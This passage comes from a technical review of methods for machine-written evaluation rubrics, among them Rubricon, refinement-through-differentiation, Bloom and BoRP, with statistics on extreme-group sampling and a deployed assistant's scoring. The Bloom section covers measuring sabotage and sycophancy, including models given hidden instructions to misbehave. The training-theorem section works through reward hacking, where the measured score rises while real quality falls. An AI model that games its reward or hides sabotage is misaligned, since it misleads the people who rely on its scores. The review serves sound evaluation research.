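With only eight answers to work from, the model may split criteria too far and write some about incidental features of style in those answers. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the overlap filter and the stopping rule to limit it. Both keep the rubric from growing indefinitely, but such a criterion could still pass them if nothing else in the rubric resembled it.

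The case for adding criteria at all rests on a bound that Shen and colleagues derive for the probability that a rubric picks the wrong answer of two. In the simplest version, the rubric has *m* criteria with equal weights. Each criterion favours the better answer by an average margin μ, its verdicts have noise with variance σ², and the noise in any two criteria has correlation ρ. Then

P(wrong) ≤ exp(−μ²m ÷ (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ])).

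The number of criteria, m, matters only through the effective number of criteria, m ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ], where ρ is the correlation between their noise. Twenty criteria count as twenty if their noise is independent, but as only about 1.9 (20 ÷ 10.5) if the correlation is 0.5. A long rubric can therefore be little better than a short one if its criteria's errors are strongly correlated. The formula also assumes that every criterion favours the better answer on average, which is why the method is designed to remove those that don't.

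Shen and colleagues also give less weight to criteria whose verdicts are correlated. The weights are proportional to Σ^(−1/2)·**1**, where Σ is the table of variances and covariances between criteria and **1** is a list of ones. Suppose three criteria have equal variances, two of them have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is independent of both. The weights are about 0.73, 0.73 and 1, so the two near-duplicates together count for 1.45 instead of 2, which reduces the double counting but doesn't eliminate it. The calculation needs no preference labels, because the correlations depend only on which criteria the answers meet.

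Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, turn the comparison between strong and weak models into a number, the strong–weak edge, and use it in more of the process:

edge = (share of "met" verdicts for the stronger model) − (share of "met" verdicts for the weaker model).

Rubricon uses five answers from the stronger model and three from the weaker one. The judge checks each answer three times, which gives 15 verdicts for the stronger model and 9 for the weaker one. For a request about a severe allergic reaction, a criterion could be "advises using an adrenaline auto-injector if there is one". If, to use made-up numbers, 12 of the 15 strong verdicts and 3 of the 9 weak verdicts are "met", the edge is the difference between the two shares, 12/15 − 3/9 = 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47, so the criterion separates the two models well. An edge near zero means the criterion doesn't separate them,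 and a negative edge means the weaker model does better on it.

In the main experiments, GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics and also supplied the strong answers, while Llama-3.1-8B supplied the weak ones. The procedure runs as follows:

1. GPT-5.1 writes five draft rubrics after reading the request, the strong answers and any expert material available. The software keeps the draft with the highest average edge.
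2. GPT-5.1 adds criteria from the four rejected drafts that fill gaps in the chosen one. It then lists everything the request explicitly asks for and writes criteria for whatever the rubric still misses.
3. GPT-5.1 writes the weakest plausible answer that still meets every criterion. A reviewer model sees only the request and this answer and lists the answer's defects, which GPT-5.1 turns into new criteria.
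4. GPT-5.1 writes an answer that is meant to be excellent and to meet every criterion. The reviewer lists what is still missing, and GPT-5.1 writes criteria for that too.
5. The software removes every criterion with an edge below −0.10, and a model removes those that an evasive or weak answer could meet.

Steps 2 to 5 then run a second time. GPT-5.1 also labels each criterion critical, major or minor, which gives it a weight of 5, 3 or 1.

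Step 3 is perhaps the most interesting part because it creates an extreme example instead of looking for one. BoRP can only find bad conversations that have already happened, whereas Rubricon writes a bad answer designed to score well, which exposes faults in the rubric that ordinary answers might not. But the edge helps little in choosing between drafts. On average, the chosen draft agreed with experts' rubrics only slightly better than the five drafts did (a correlation of 0.364 compared with 0.359).

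Tkachenko and colleagues publish a HealthBench rubric at each stage. It is for a prompt in which a user says a friend has eaten peanuts, has severe throat swelling and difficulty breathing, and is turning pale, and asks whether to just take over-the-counter medicine. The chosen draft has 19 criteria. When a judge applies it to answers from eight models, the resulting ranking of the models has a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with the ranking under the physicians' rubric. Adding four criteria from the rejected drafts lowers the correlation to 0.42.

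One added criterion caused much of the trouble by requiring the answer not to state with certainty that the friend has anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written that this was anaphylaxis and Gemini 2.5 Flash had written that it could be, so Gemini's answer moved ahead of Claude's, although Claude's scores higher on the physicians' rubric. Pruning removed this criterion along with six others that even a weak answer could meet, and the correlation rose to 0.93. In a second published example, about the availability of an anaesthetic in rural Nigeria, the correlation rose much less, from 0.63 to 0.68.

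Pruning helped in the peanut case, but it removed the kind of criterion that Shen and colleagues warn about. They note that people may prefer caution, brevity, calibrated uncertainty or a refusal even where the stronger model doesn't provide it. In such areas they recommend turning the filter off or comparing several strong models. If the friend had only a few hives, a doctor might well want the answer to admit uncertainty, but the software would still drop that criterion if GPT-5.1's answers expressed less uncertainty than Llama's.

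Small samples are another weakness. Suppose the stronger model's answers meet a useful criterion 90% of the time and the weaker model's 80% of the time. With five strong answers and three weak ones, chance would put the edge below −0.10 about one time in five, even if the judge never made a mistake. This happens if all three weak answers meet the criterion and one strong answer misses it. Rubricon reuses the same eight answers in the second round, so that round can't correct the error. More answers would help, and generating them costs little compared with an expert's time.

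Tkachenko and colleagues present the method as requiring no human annotation. The procedure itself requires none, but in their experiments GPT-5.1 also received an expert's step-by-step reasoning for finance and law tasks, and an example answer written by a person for HealthBench. Expert material can also mislead the model. In an experiment they abandoned, a model looked for flaws in an answer by comparing it with an expert's, and the resulting criteria treated that expert's particular choices as requirements. They recommend that experts always review the finished rubric.

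### The two best answers

A rubric written by comparing strong answers with weak ones may do little to distinguish excellent answers from very good ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that this distinction matters most when a rubric is used to train a model. Their method, refinement-through-differentiation, therefore compares only the best answers available.

GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the request alone, with weights from 1 to 3. In the version with the most varied examples, the pool contains 16 answers from leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each round then has three steps:

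1. A judge scores every answer in the pool with the current rubric.
2. The software takes the two answers with the highest scores.
3. GPT-4.1 reads both answers and the rubric, along with an instruction that the rubric doesn't distinguish well enough between good answers. It adds, rewrites, splits or deletes criteria and returns a full new rubric.

Zhang and colleagues show how this works with a question about a girl who has repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye, chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro both identify a blood clot in the cavernous sinus, a large vein behind the eyes, and call it an emergency. Each earns 18 of 20 points. GPT-4.1 then revises the rubric, and the new version includes these two criteria:

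| New criterion | Points | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Notes that other cranial nerves may be affected | 1 | Met | Not met |

The tie becomes 25 to 22 out of 27. The imaging criterion seems sensible, since a doctor would want a scan before settling on this diagnosis. But the second answer has the advantage of explaining how an infection near the eye could spread through the veins to the cavernous sinus, and the new rubric has no criterion for that. GPT-4.1 had no label showing which answer was better, so it used its own view of medicine to decide which differences earned points.

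The method also has no equivalent of the preference check or the strong–weak edge, so it doesn't test whether better answers are more likely to meet a new criterion. GPT-4.1 is told to write objective criteria that don't overlap and deal with one thing each, with the suggestion that an answer should fail about half of them. When two answers are almost equally good, the model still has to find a difference between them, which may be trivial.

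Choosing the pair with the current rubric can also leave the rubric's errors uncorrected. If the first rubric scores an excellent answer too low, perhaps because the answer takes an unusual approach, that answer may never reach the top two. GPT-4.1 then never receives it and can't use it to correct the rubric. Occasionally adding a random answer to the comparison would be an easy way to reduce this risk.

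### Starting from a description

Researchers who already know which behaviour they want to measure may not need examples. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source tool that measures how often and how severely a model shows a given behaviour, such as sabotage or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researcher describes the behaviour and can attach example transcripts. A language model expands the description into a fuller account of how the behaviour appears and why it matters, and summarises any examples.

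Later stages of Bloom reuse this account. Models invent scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, run them on the target model, and score each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. A score of 7 or more usually counts as showing the behaviour. The grading standard is only partly machine-written, because a model elaborates the definition but the researchers developed the judge's general set-up by hand and revised it repeatedly after reading transcripts.

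To validate the scores, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts themselves and compared their labels with the scores of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Both had an advantage, because the researchers had used those models' errors to refine the prompts. Opus 4.1 and the researchers agreed most consistently on very low and very high scores, much as HealthBench's physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers. This pattern suits Bloom, which mainly counts severe cases, but would be less useful for ranking mild ones.

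They also gave models hidden instructions to behave in ten unusual ways. For nine of the ten behaviours, Bloom's scores distinguished these models from the same models without the instructions. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. Adding example transcripts made no noticeable difference.

The test behind this last result favoured descriptions, since each behaviour had already been put into words as a written instruction. It therefore doesn't show that examples are unnecessary. BoRP, by contrast, is meant for cases where people can recognise a good conversation but can't explain what makes it good. Examples can also reveal what needs describing. Anthropic offers Bloom alongside Petri, a tool that explores a model's behaviour through varied conversations and can bring up problems that nobody had specified. A researcher can find a few cases with Petri,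 describe what they have in common, and then use Bloom to measure how widespread the behaviour is.

### The methods side by side

All of these methods still depend on people somewhere, even when a model writes every criterion.

| Method | What the rubric writer sees | What decides which examples are better | Check on the rubric | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoRP | Three high and three low conversations for each of three drafts | The polarization index | Merging keeps features that several drafts share | Choosing the dimension, editing the rubric if they wish, correcting scores |
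| OpenRubrics | A better and a worse answer to one request | Existing scores or labels, automatic checks, or reward models | The same model must reproduce the preference | Supplying some of the preferences |
| Multi-Head ProbeRM | A better and a worse answer to each of 70 requests | Existing preference labels | A separate judge must reproduce the preference within ten attempts | Supplying the preferences |
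| CDRRM | Profiles of a better and a worse answer, with quotations | Labels from the OpenRubrics data | A judge must reproduce the preference | Supplying some of the preferences |
| Recursive Rubric Decomposition | Eight answers from two strong models | The assumption that GPT-4o beats Llama3-8B | Filters remove criteria that favour the weaker model or overlap | Choosing the models |
| Rubricon | Strong answers, plus expert material if available | The assumption that GPT-5.1 beats Llama-3.1-8B | Pruning removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 or that a weak answer could meet | Choosing the models, supplying expert material, reviewing the result |
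| Refinement-through-differentiation | The two best answers in each round | The current rubric picks the pair, and GPT-4.1 decides which differences count | None | Choosing the models that supply answers |
| Bloom | A description, with optional transcripts | The researcher | Comparison with 40 hand-labelled transcripts and ten altered models | Describing the behaviour, refining the judge's set-up |

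## What extreme examples can and cannot teach

Most of these methods show the rubric writer good examples next to bad ones, because differences between extremes are easy to notice. Zhang and colleagues instead compare only the two best answers. That comparison matters mainly in training, because training pushes a model towards whatever its reward scores highest.

### Upper and lower groups

Exam writers have long checked their questions by comparing high and low scorers. They rank the students by total score, take a group from each end, and subtract:

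discrimination index = (share of the upper group answering correctly) − (share of the lower group answering correctly).

Suppose 100 students sit an exam and the upper and lower groups have 27 students each. If 24 of the upper group and 9 of the lower group get a question right, its index is 0.89 − 0.33 = 0.56. *Decreasing the options’ number in multiple choice questions*, a study of exams for senior medical students, rates anything above 0.4 as excellent and anything below 0.2 as poor. A negative index means the weaker students did better, which is usually a sign of a faulty question.

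Rubricon's strong–weak edge is the same calculation, with criteria in place of questions and two models in place of two groups of students. Its edge filter is lenient by exam standards. It removes only criteria with an edge below −0.10, so it can keep many that barely separate the models. A stricter cut-off would be hard to justify with only eight answers per request.

The groups of 27 come from a rule that the psychologist Truman Kelley published in 1939. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) traces the rule to a 1928 paper that had already credited Kelley with the derivation. John Flanagan, who later developed the critical incident technique, used the rule in 1939 to make a chart that saved test developers from calculating correlations by hand.

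Comparing more extreme groups makes a difference easier to see, but the groups are smaller, so the shares are noisier. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top and bottom halves of a class are on average 1.6 standard deviations apart, the top and bottom 27% are 2.4 apart, and the top and bottom 5% are 4.1 apart. When the relationship is weak, 27% is the best compromise. Fowler (1992), in *Using the extreme groups strategy when measures are not normally distributed*, found by simulation that roughly the same percentage works for other distributions, except a uniform one.

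BoRP faces a different problem. An exam writer has one class of students, whereas BoRP can draw on a very large number of conversations but shows the teacher only three from each end. With the number of examples fixed, there is no trade-off, and more extreme examples always make a real relationship easier to detect. Preacher and colleagues give the gain over the same number of examples from the whole range as

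gain = √(1 + xh ÷ p),

where p is the share of cases in each tail, x is the z-score at the cut-off, and h is the height of the normal curve there. The gain is 1.36 for the top and bottom quarters and 2.68 for the top and bottom 1%. Statistical power depends on the square root of the sample size, so six conversations from the 1% tails are worth about 43 ordinary ones (6 × 2.68²) for detecting a weak linear trend. This is a good argument for BoRP's approach, as long as its ranking is accurate.

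### What the contrast exaggerates

Looking only at the best and worst answers also makes relationships look stronger than they are. Suppose a feature, such as giving a concrete example, has a correlation of 0.30 with quality across all answers. The expected correlation rises to 0.39 if we keep only the top and bottom quarters, and to 0.64 if we keep only the top and bottom 1%. In the 1% groups, the feature seems to explain about 42% of the variation in quality, although it explains only 9% across all answers.

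This doesn't change the direction of the relationship. *Extreme Groups Designs* (Preacher, 2015) adds that the slope, the expected change in one measure for each unit of the other, stays unbiased if the relationship is linear. A teacher model can therefore learn from extreme cases that examples are associated with higher quality, but it will probably overestimate how much they matter. This is a bigger problem for weighted checklists than for BoRP, which sets its final scores using labelled conversations.

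A large difference between the groups can also come from the wrong trait. *Item discrimination*, a paper on test design, warns that a question may separate students unusually well because it also measures something like test-wiseness, which tends to go with ability but isn't what the exam is meant to measure. Methods that treat the most discriminating questions as the best favor such questions. Rubricon similarly keeps the draft with the highest average edge. If GPT-5.1 uses more headings than Llama-3.1-8B, a criterion that rewards clear sections will get a high edge whether or not headings help readers.

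Some apparent extremes are also ordinary cases that were measured badly. Preacher and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases measured twice, with a correlation of 0.80 between the two measurements. Only 69% of the cases in the top and bottom quarters the first time were in the same quarter the second time. At that rate, three conversations chosen as bad would all stay in the bottom quarter only about a third of the time (0.69³ = 0.33). BoRP should do better if it samples from the far ends of a large pool, where even a noisy index rarely selects an ordinary case. Only one of the 500 extreme cases in the simulation moved from one end to the other, so a conversation wrongly presented as terrible is more likely to be mediocre than excellent.

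### The missing middle

Extreme groups contain no information about the cases between them, which is the most serious drawback for a five-level rubric. Suppose the worst answers to a medical question are two lines long and the best are a full page, while many middling answers ramble for three pages. A teacher model that sees only the extremes could reasonably conclude that longer is better and that an answer that deserves a 3 is about half a page long. The rambling answers would then score too high.

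In 1961 the statistician Leonard Feldt, who worked out much of the theory of extreme groups, advised using such groups only when "the assumption of linearity is strongly tenable". Sun and colleagues assume linearity when they have BoRP's teacher interpolate the middle levels.

This works reasonably well for dimensions where the scores mark different amounts of much the same thing. Sun and colleagues also had the teacher write a rubric for verbosity, for example. An answer that scores 1 has no unnecessary words, a 2 has perhaps one filler phrase, a 3 has some light padding, a 4 has clearly superfluous content, and a 5 has a great deal of it.

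User acceptance is harder to interpolate. In the published rubric, a conversation that starts badly and ends well earns a 4, and the reverse earns a 2. Neither pattern is a milder form of praise or insult, so these rules probably didn't come from interpolating between extremes. A language model has an advantage over a statistical formula because its training text describes many middling cases, but what it learns from that text doesn't come from the extreme examples.

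Test designers can also handle the middle by choosing questions that separate neighbouring groups of examinees. Robert Arthur Jackson did this and found that measurement error was smallest at the boundaries between the groups, though his results came from few cases. Questions like these are hard to find, so the technique works best with a large stock of questions. The equivalent for BoRP would be to show the teacher some 2s next to some 3s, but a person or a stronger model would have to select them because BoRP's index isn't designed to tell them apart.

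### A parallel from interpretability

Researchers who study the inside of language models have had a similar problem labelling neurons, the individual units of a network. A neuron's activation is a number that is high for some texts and low for others. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers often collect the texts with the highest activations and look for what they have in common. In 2023, researchers automated this by having GPT-4 write the labels for neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model.

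*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) gave evidence that labels based on a neuron's top texts can mislead. In BERT, an early language model from Google, a neuron's top texts often suggested one simple concept, but texts from another dataset could suggest a different one. The paper attributed this partly to the geometry of the model's internal representations and partly to the narrowness of common text collections, each of which covers only a small part of possible English sentences. BoRP's examples come from a single product, so its rubric could have the same weakness if the users or their requests change.

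*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) later tested whether sampling examples from the whole activation range helps. The study used features, which are patterns of activity that a tool called a sparse autoencoder extracts from a model. Features are often easier to interpret than neurons. For each of more than 500 features, Llama 3.1 70B read examples and wrote a label. Another model then used the label to predict which new texts would activate the feature. The test included 100 texts that activated it, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 that didn't.

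Labels written from the strongest examples were less accurate on average than labels written from the whole range, though some of the latter were too broad to mean much. The labels from the strongest examples were concise and good at ruling out texts that didn't activate the feature, but they missed many that activated it weakly. A rubric written from extreme conversations could similarly recognise a user who writes "Awesome" but miss one who is quietly satisfied.

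Paulo and colleagues also point out that a test on only the strongest activations would have hidden the problem. Similarly, if developers check a rubric only on clearly good and clearly bad answers, it may pass easily and still fail on the ordinary answers that make up most traffic.

Researchers haven't settled on one way to sample examples. To avoid outliers, *FADE* (2025) draws from the top 1,000 texts for each feature instead of taking the very highest, and it leaves more complex sampling to future work. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses the ten sentences with the highest activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten top examples with five from each quarter of the activation range. This last approach would be easy to copy in BoRP, which already computes an index for every conversation. Giving the teacher a few conversations from near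 the middle of the ranking, without scores, would at least show it what ordinary ones look like.

Better sampling doesn't remove the need for an outside check. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise using language models to both write and evaluate labels, because errors the models share can go unnoticed. The researchers compare labels from three models and have people inspect selected cases, but they concede that models may agree because they share biases. BoRP's three drafts are a weaker safeguard, since the same teacher writes all of them.

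### Comparing the best answers

A rubric that separates good answers from bad ones may still rank the good ones poorly. Preacher and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary 15-question test of medium difficulty. Its reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, is 0.88 for the top and bottom quarters combined but only 0.35 within the top quarter. Strong candidates get most of the questions right, so it is hard to tell from their scores who is best. Harder questions would help, and the rubric equivalent is criteria that some excellent answers fail. Zhang and colleagues ask GPT-4.1 to write such criteria.

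They also prove a theorem about why this matters in training. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for high-scoring answers and penalises it for moving too far from the model it started as. A number called β sets the size of the penalty, so a smaller β gives the reward more influence. In the ideal solution, each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. This factor grows exponentially with the score, so the highest-scoring answers soon dominate.

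The theorem makes two main assumptions:

1. The true reward is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among the starting model's answers to a request. An answer with a true reward of 0.9 is therefore better than 90% of them.
2. The flawed reward also gives scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, but may give them to the wrong answers. A function f turns each answer's true reward into the score it receives.

The expected true reward after training is then

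∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du ÷ [β(e^(1/β) − 1)].

Here u is the score an answer receives and f⁻¹(u) is its true reward. The formula is a weighted average of true rewards, with exponentially more weight on answers that receive high scores. Under the first assumption, it also equals the win rate, which is the chance that the trained model's answer is better than a random answer from the starting model. How far the trained model moves from the starting model depends only on β, so we can compare different errors fairly.

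Suppose a reward ranks the bottom 90% of answers correctly but reverses the order of the top 10%. The best answer then gets a score of 0.9, and an answer whose true score is 0.9 gets a score of 1. The table gives the win rates for this reward and three others.

| Reward | Win rate at β = 0.1 | Win rate at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 0.900 | 0.980 |
| Bottom tenth reversed | 0.900 | 0.980 |
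| Top tenth reversed | 0.890 | 0.919 |
| Top tenth correct, everything else reversed | 0.642 | 0.974 |

With the correct reward, training with β = 0.1 does about as well as picking the best of nine answers from the starting model, and β = 0.02 about as well as picking the best of 49. Reversing the bottom tenth changes the win rate by about a millionth even at β = 0.1, because the trained model almost never gives answers with such low scores. Reversing the top tenth lowers the win rate by 0.010 at β = 0.1 but by 0.061 at β = 0.02.

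With the top tenth reversed, reducing β helps only up to a point. The win rate peaks at about 0.925 when β is near 0.04, then falls towards 0.90 even as the measured score keeps rising, which is a simple case of reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues say performance collapses when the top is wrong, but a collapse would take a larger error than this one, because even the answers this reward favours most are better than 90% of what the starting model produces.

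The last row of the table qualifies their other conclusion, that ranking the best answers correctly is enough. This is nearly true at β = 0.02, but at β = 0.1 a reward that is accurate only for the top tenth of answers does much worse than one that is inaccurate only for the top tenth (0.642 against 0.890). A model that still gives many mediocre answers needs a reward that distinguishes them from bad ones.

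The theorem's assumptions also exclude some common faults of rubrics. The theorem assumes an evenly spread reward, which has no ties, but under a rubric many answers can meet the same criteria and get the same score. Ties at the top do less harm than a reversed ranking. If the whole top tenth received the same score, the win rate would approach 0.95 as β shrank, halfway between the results for a correct ranking and a reversed one. The theorem also assumes that the function f gives equally good answers the same score, so it doesn't cover a judge that prefers the longer of two equally good answers. Training with such a judge could make answers longer without making them better.

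### Monitoring and training

Contrasting the top and bottom conversations is a sensible way to start a rubric for monitoring a live assistant. The rubric will work best for counting very bad conversations, which resemble the examples the teacher saw. An average satisfaction score depends much more on middling conversations, so the developers should add some to the examples and test the finished rubric on a random sample of traffic. Using extremes as a starting point fits Preacher's view that extreme groups may be most useful in pilot studies, where the aim is to find promising patterns that a fuller study can check.

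The best examples for building a training rubric probably change as the model improves. A rubric based on good and bad answers should be adequate at first, when the model still makes obvious mistakes. Later, comparisons among the best answers become more valuable. But the theorem is about the starting model's own best answers, while Zhang and colleagues take their examples from much stronger models. We can't tell from the theorem whether criteria that separate two answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro will also separate two answers by a small model in training.

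Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 requests by checking how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on which answer was better. The harder pairs came from Qwen3-8B and the easier ones from Qwen3-8B-Base, the weaker model they train.

| Rubric | Agreement on stronger answers | Agreement on weaker answers |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the request alone | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.2% | 67.9% |
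| Refined with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined with four pairs from various leading models | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Refining the rubrics with four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised agreement by 8.9 points on the stronger answers and 2.7 on the weaker ones, as expected from the argument for comparing top answers. The benefit of more varied examples is less clear, since differences of a point or two could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, so the test measures how well they capture that model's preferences, not whether an expert would agree.

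The result is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues counted every tie as an error, so agreement can be below 50% without being worse than guessing. A longer or more detailed rubric will usually produce fewer ties even if its new criteria are irrelevant. Breaking ties at random in about 18% of the pairs would have produced the same 8.9-point gain, because half of those guesses would be right. Reporting ties separately from wrong choices would show how much of the improvement came from better judgment.

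## What one live deployment shows

Sun and colleagues built BoRP for monitoring and tested it on conversations from a live Alibaba assistant. Their paper has a January 2026 version and a later revision with some important changes. For example, the revision fixes the sign problem in the polarization index by dividing a conversation's distance from the centroid by the average distance instead of taking a z-score. The second factor is therefore never negative, so a conversation with a short vector close to the centroid can no longer land in the high group by mistake.

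### What earns a high score

The user acceptance rubric grades the user's reaction from 1 (insults) to 5 (open praise). Read literally, its middle levels produce some odd scores. Someone who asks for a cover letter and then asks the assistant to mention her Spanish gets a 2, the level for friction, but if she asks for a second letter to another employer, she gets a 4. Asking for changes is a normal part of drafting and needn't mean the draft was bad. A user who got exactly what he needed and closed the window gets a 3, the same as one who gave up in silence.

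An answer's correctness matters only if the user notices it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well on single-turn conversations, where the user never reacts.

It is also unclear how much of this rubric a machine wrote. Sun and colleagues call it "bootstrapped" in one appendix and BoRP's "expert rubric" in another, and in the revision they add that domain experts review and refine the criteria.

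### Agreement on 700 conversations

The main test uses 700 production conversations that experts scored from 1 to 5 with this rubric. Sun and colleagues split them into five parts and tested the probe on each part after training it on the other four. They compared the probe with language models that received the rubric in a prompt and wrote out a score. They also included M-Prometheus, a model other researchers had fine-tuned for judging.

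| Scorer | Krippendorff's alpha | Pearson's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BoRP probe on Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| BoRP probe on Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| BoRP probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-Max, prompted | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| M-Prometheus (based on Qwen2.5-14B) | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The probe on Qwen3-14B agreed with the experts much more closely than the same model did when prompted, and somewhat more closely than the far larger Qwen3-Max did. But the comparison is uneven, because in each round the probe learned from about 560 conversations with expert scores, while the prompted judges had only the rubric. Some of the probe's lead probably comes from learning how these experts score.

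The lead over Qwen3-Max can't come only from correcting a judge that marks everything too high or too low, because such shifts don't affect Pearson's correlation, and the lead is just as large by that measure. A fairer test would include some of the scored conversations in Qwen3-Max's prompt.

The 14B probe's performance depends heavily on how it is trained. Its alpha falls to 0.62, no better than prompting the same model, without the step that thins out middling conversations and repeats extreme ones. It falls to 0.55 when principal component analysis replaces partial least squares.

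M-Prometheus has to write feedback before it gives a score, which may also explain part of the 0.20 lead over it that Sun and colleagues attribute to their method of judging. The ordinary Qwen2.5-14B reached an alpha of 0.245 when it had to reason first, but 0.565 when it gave just a score. Against the score-only prompt, the probe's lead on the same model shrinks to about 0.125.

### Cost

The case for BoRP is stronger on cost. With the 8B model, one A100 (a data-centre chip that Sun and colleagues price at $2 an hour) scores 57,800 conversations an hour, or about 1.4 million a day. That is $3.46 per 100,000 conversations, which they round up to $4. They put the cost of prompting at $28 for Qwen3-14B and $124 for Qwen3-Max.

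The last figure is too low. An average conversation has 2,700 input tokens (word fragments) and 200 output tokens, and Qwen3-Max costs $0.46 per million input tokens and $1.80 per million output tokens. At those prices, 100,000 conversations cost $160, including $124 for input. BoRP is therefore about 46 times cheaper than Qwen3-Max, while Sun and colleagues report "more than 30". The first version also misprinted the cost for GPT-4o, which should be about $677 judging by the other ratios in the same table.

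The cheap model isn't the most accurate one, though. The introduction to the revised paper lists the alpha of 0.80 and the $4 price as advantages of the same method, but the alpha belongs to the 14B probe and the price to the 8B probe, which only matches Qwen3-Max. The prices also leave out the experts' time. That time is mostly spent once, because the same 700 labels can train a probe on a newer model. Moving from Qwen2.5-14B to Qwen3-14B raised alpha from 0.69 to 0.80 without any new labels.

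### A/B tests

Cheap scores for every conversation are useful in A/B tests, which give two random groups of users different versions of a product and compare the averages. The difficulty is noise. If one group happens to contain more people who are always pleased, its average will be higher whichever version it gets. CUPED, a technique that Deng and colleagues introduced in 2013, uses data from before the test to remove some of this noise:

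adjusted score = Y − θ(X − average X)

Y is a user's score during the test, X is their score before it, and θ is the slope that best predicts Y from X. If θ is 0.2 and a user scored one point above average before the test, CUPED subtracts 0.2 from their test score. Since random assignment makes X the same on average in both groups, the adjustment doesn't bias the comparison. It reduces the variance by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between X and Y.

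In the first version of the paper, ρ was 0.212. Its square is 0.045, which matches the reported variance reduction of 4.5%. The number of users a test needs is proportional to the variance, so the fall from 235,000 users to 225,000 is also about right. This saving is small, and ρ would have to be about 0.71 to halve the number of users.

The revision describes the 4.5% as a "further" reduction from replacing an older yes-or-no measure of satisfaction with BoRP's scores. That is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.212, which accounts for the whole 4.5% compared with no adjustment. If the old measure correlated with its own past values even slightly, the gain from replacing it must have been smaller than 4.5%.

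A lower variance also doesn't mean that the score measures the right thing. CUPED lowers the variance of any measure that stays fairly stable from week to week, including how polite a user is. Sun and colleagues say the new scores reliably detect small improvements that yes-or-no measures miss, but they give no examples. A few product changes that raised the score and later brought more users back would be much better evidence.

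### Who wrote the labels

All the agreement figures depend on the experts' labels, which the two versions of the paper describe differently. According to the first, Qwen3-Max drafted the scores and experts corrected them. According to the revision, experts produced all 700 labels without the teacher. Yet the alphas in the first version (0.796 and 0.727 for the two Qwen3 probes, 0.733 for Qwen3-Max and 0.619 for Qwen3-14B) round to the figures in the revision. New labels would almost certainly have changed at least one of them, so the labels are probably the same, in which case one of the descriptions is wrong.

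People who correct a draft tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this with 410 crowdworkers, who tagged excerpts from community conversations, mostly about vaccination, with themes from a fixed list. Five people tagged each excerpt. Of the tags GPT-4 suggested, 40% were chosen by a majority when people worked without seeing the suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when people saw them first. People who saw the suggestions worked no faster but felt more confident.

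The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better than it was. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The number of excerpts for one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

Schroeder and colleagues point out that crowdworkers on a subjective task may be easier to sway than experts, but trained people can be swayed too. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), five students with months of practice marked the grammatical structure of 360 sentences, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting a program's output. Two programs each scored about 82% when measured against the labels made from scratch. When they were measured against corrected output from the first program, the first scored 89% and the second 85%. Other students,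 who compared the versions without knowing where they came from, more often preferred the labels made from scratch.

Some errors are also much harder to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The participants caught 82% of misspelled numbers but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the task's definitions. The study had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how much of this was due to anchoring. Still, most errors in a draft satisfaction score would be of the harder kind, because deciding whether a request for changes is friction or a sign of interest means applying a definition.

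However, *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) found that suggestions raised both agreement and accuracy among student annotators, who still corrected many of the model's mistakes.

The BoRP figures suggest that the experts changed the drafts quite a lot. If they had simply approved them, Qwen3-Max's own scores would match the final labels almost perfectly, assuming it drafted the labels with a prompt much like the one in the test. But its alpha is only 0.73. Anchoring would also help Qwen3-Max at least as much as the probe, so it is an unlikely explanation for the probe's lead.

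Shared suggestions more plausibly explain part of the experts' agreement of more than 0.90, an effect Beck and colleagues also warn about. The rubric may also have raised agreement, since its levels depend on visible signs such as thanks and insults. People can agree much more easily on whether a user said "Awesome" than on whether a doctor should have ordered a scan.

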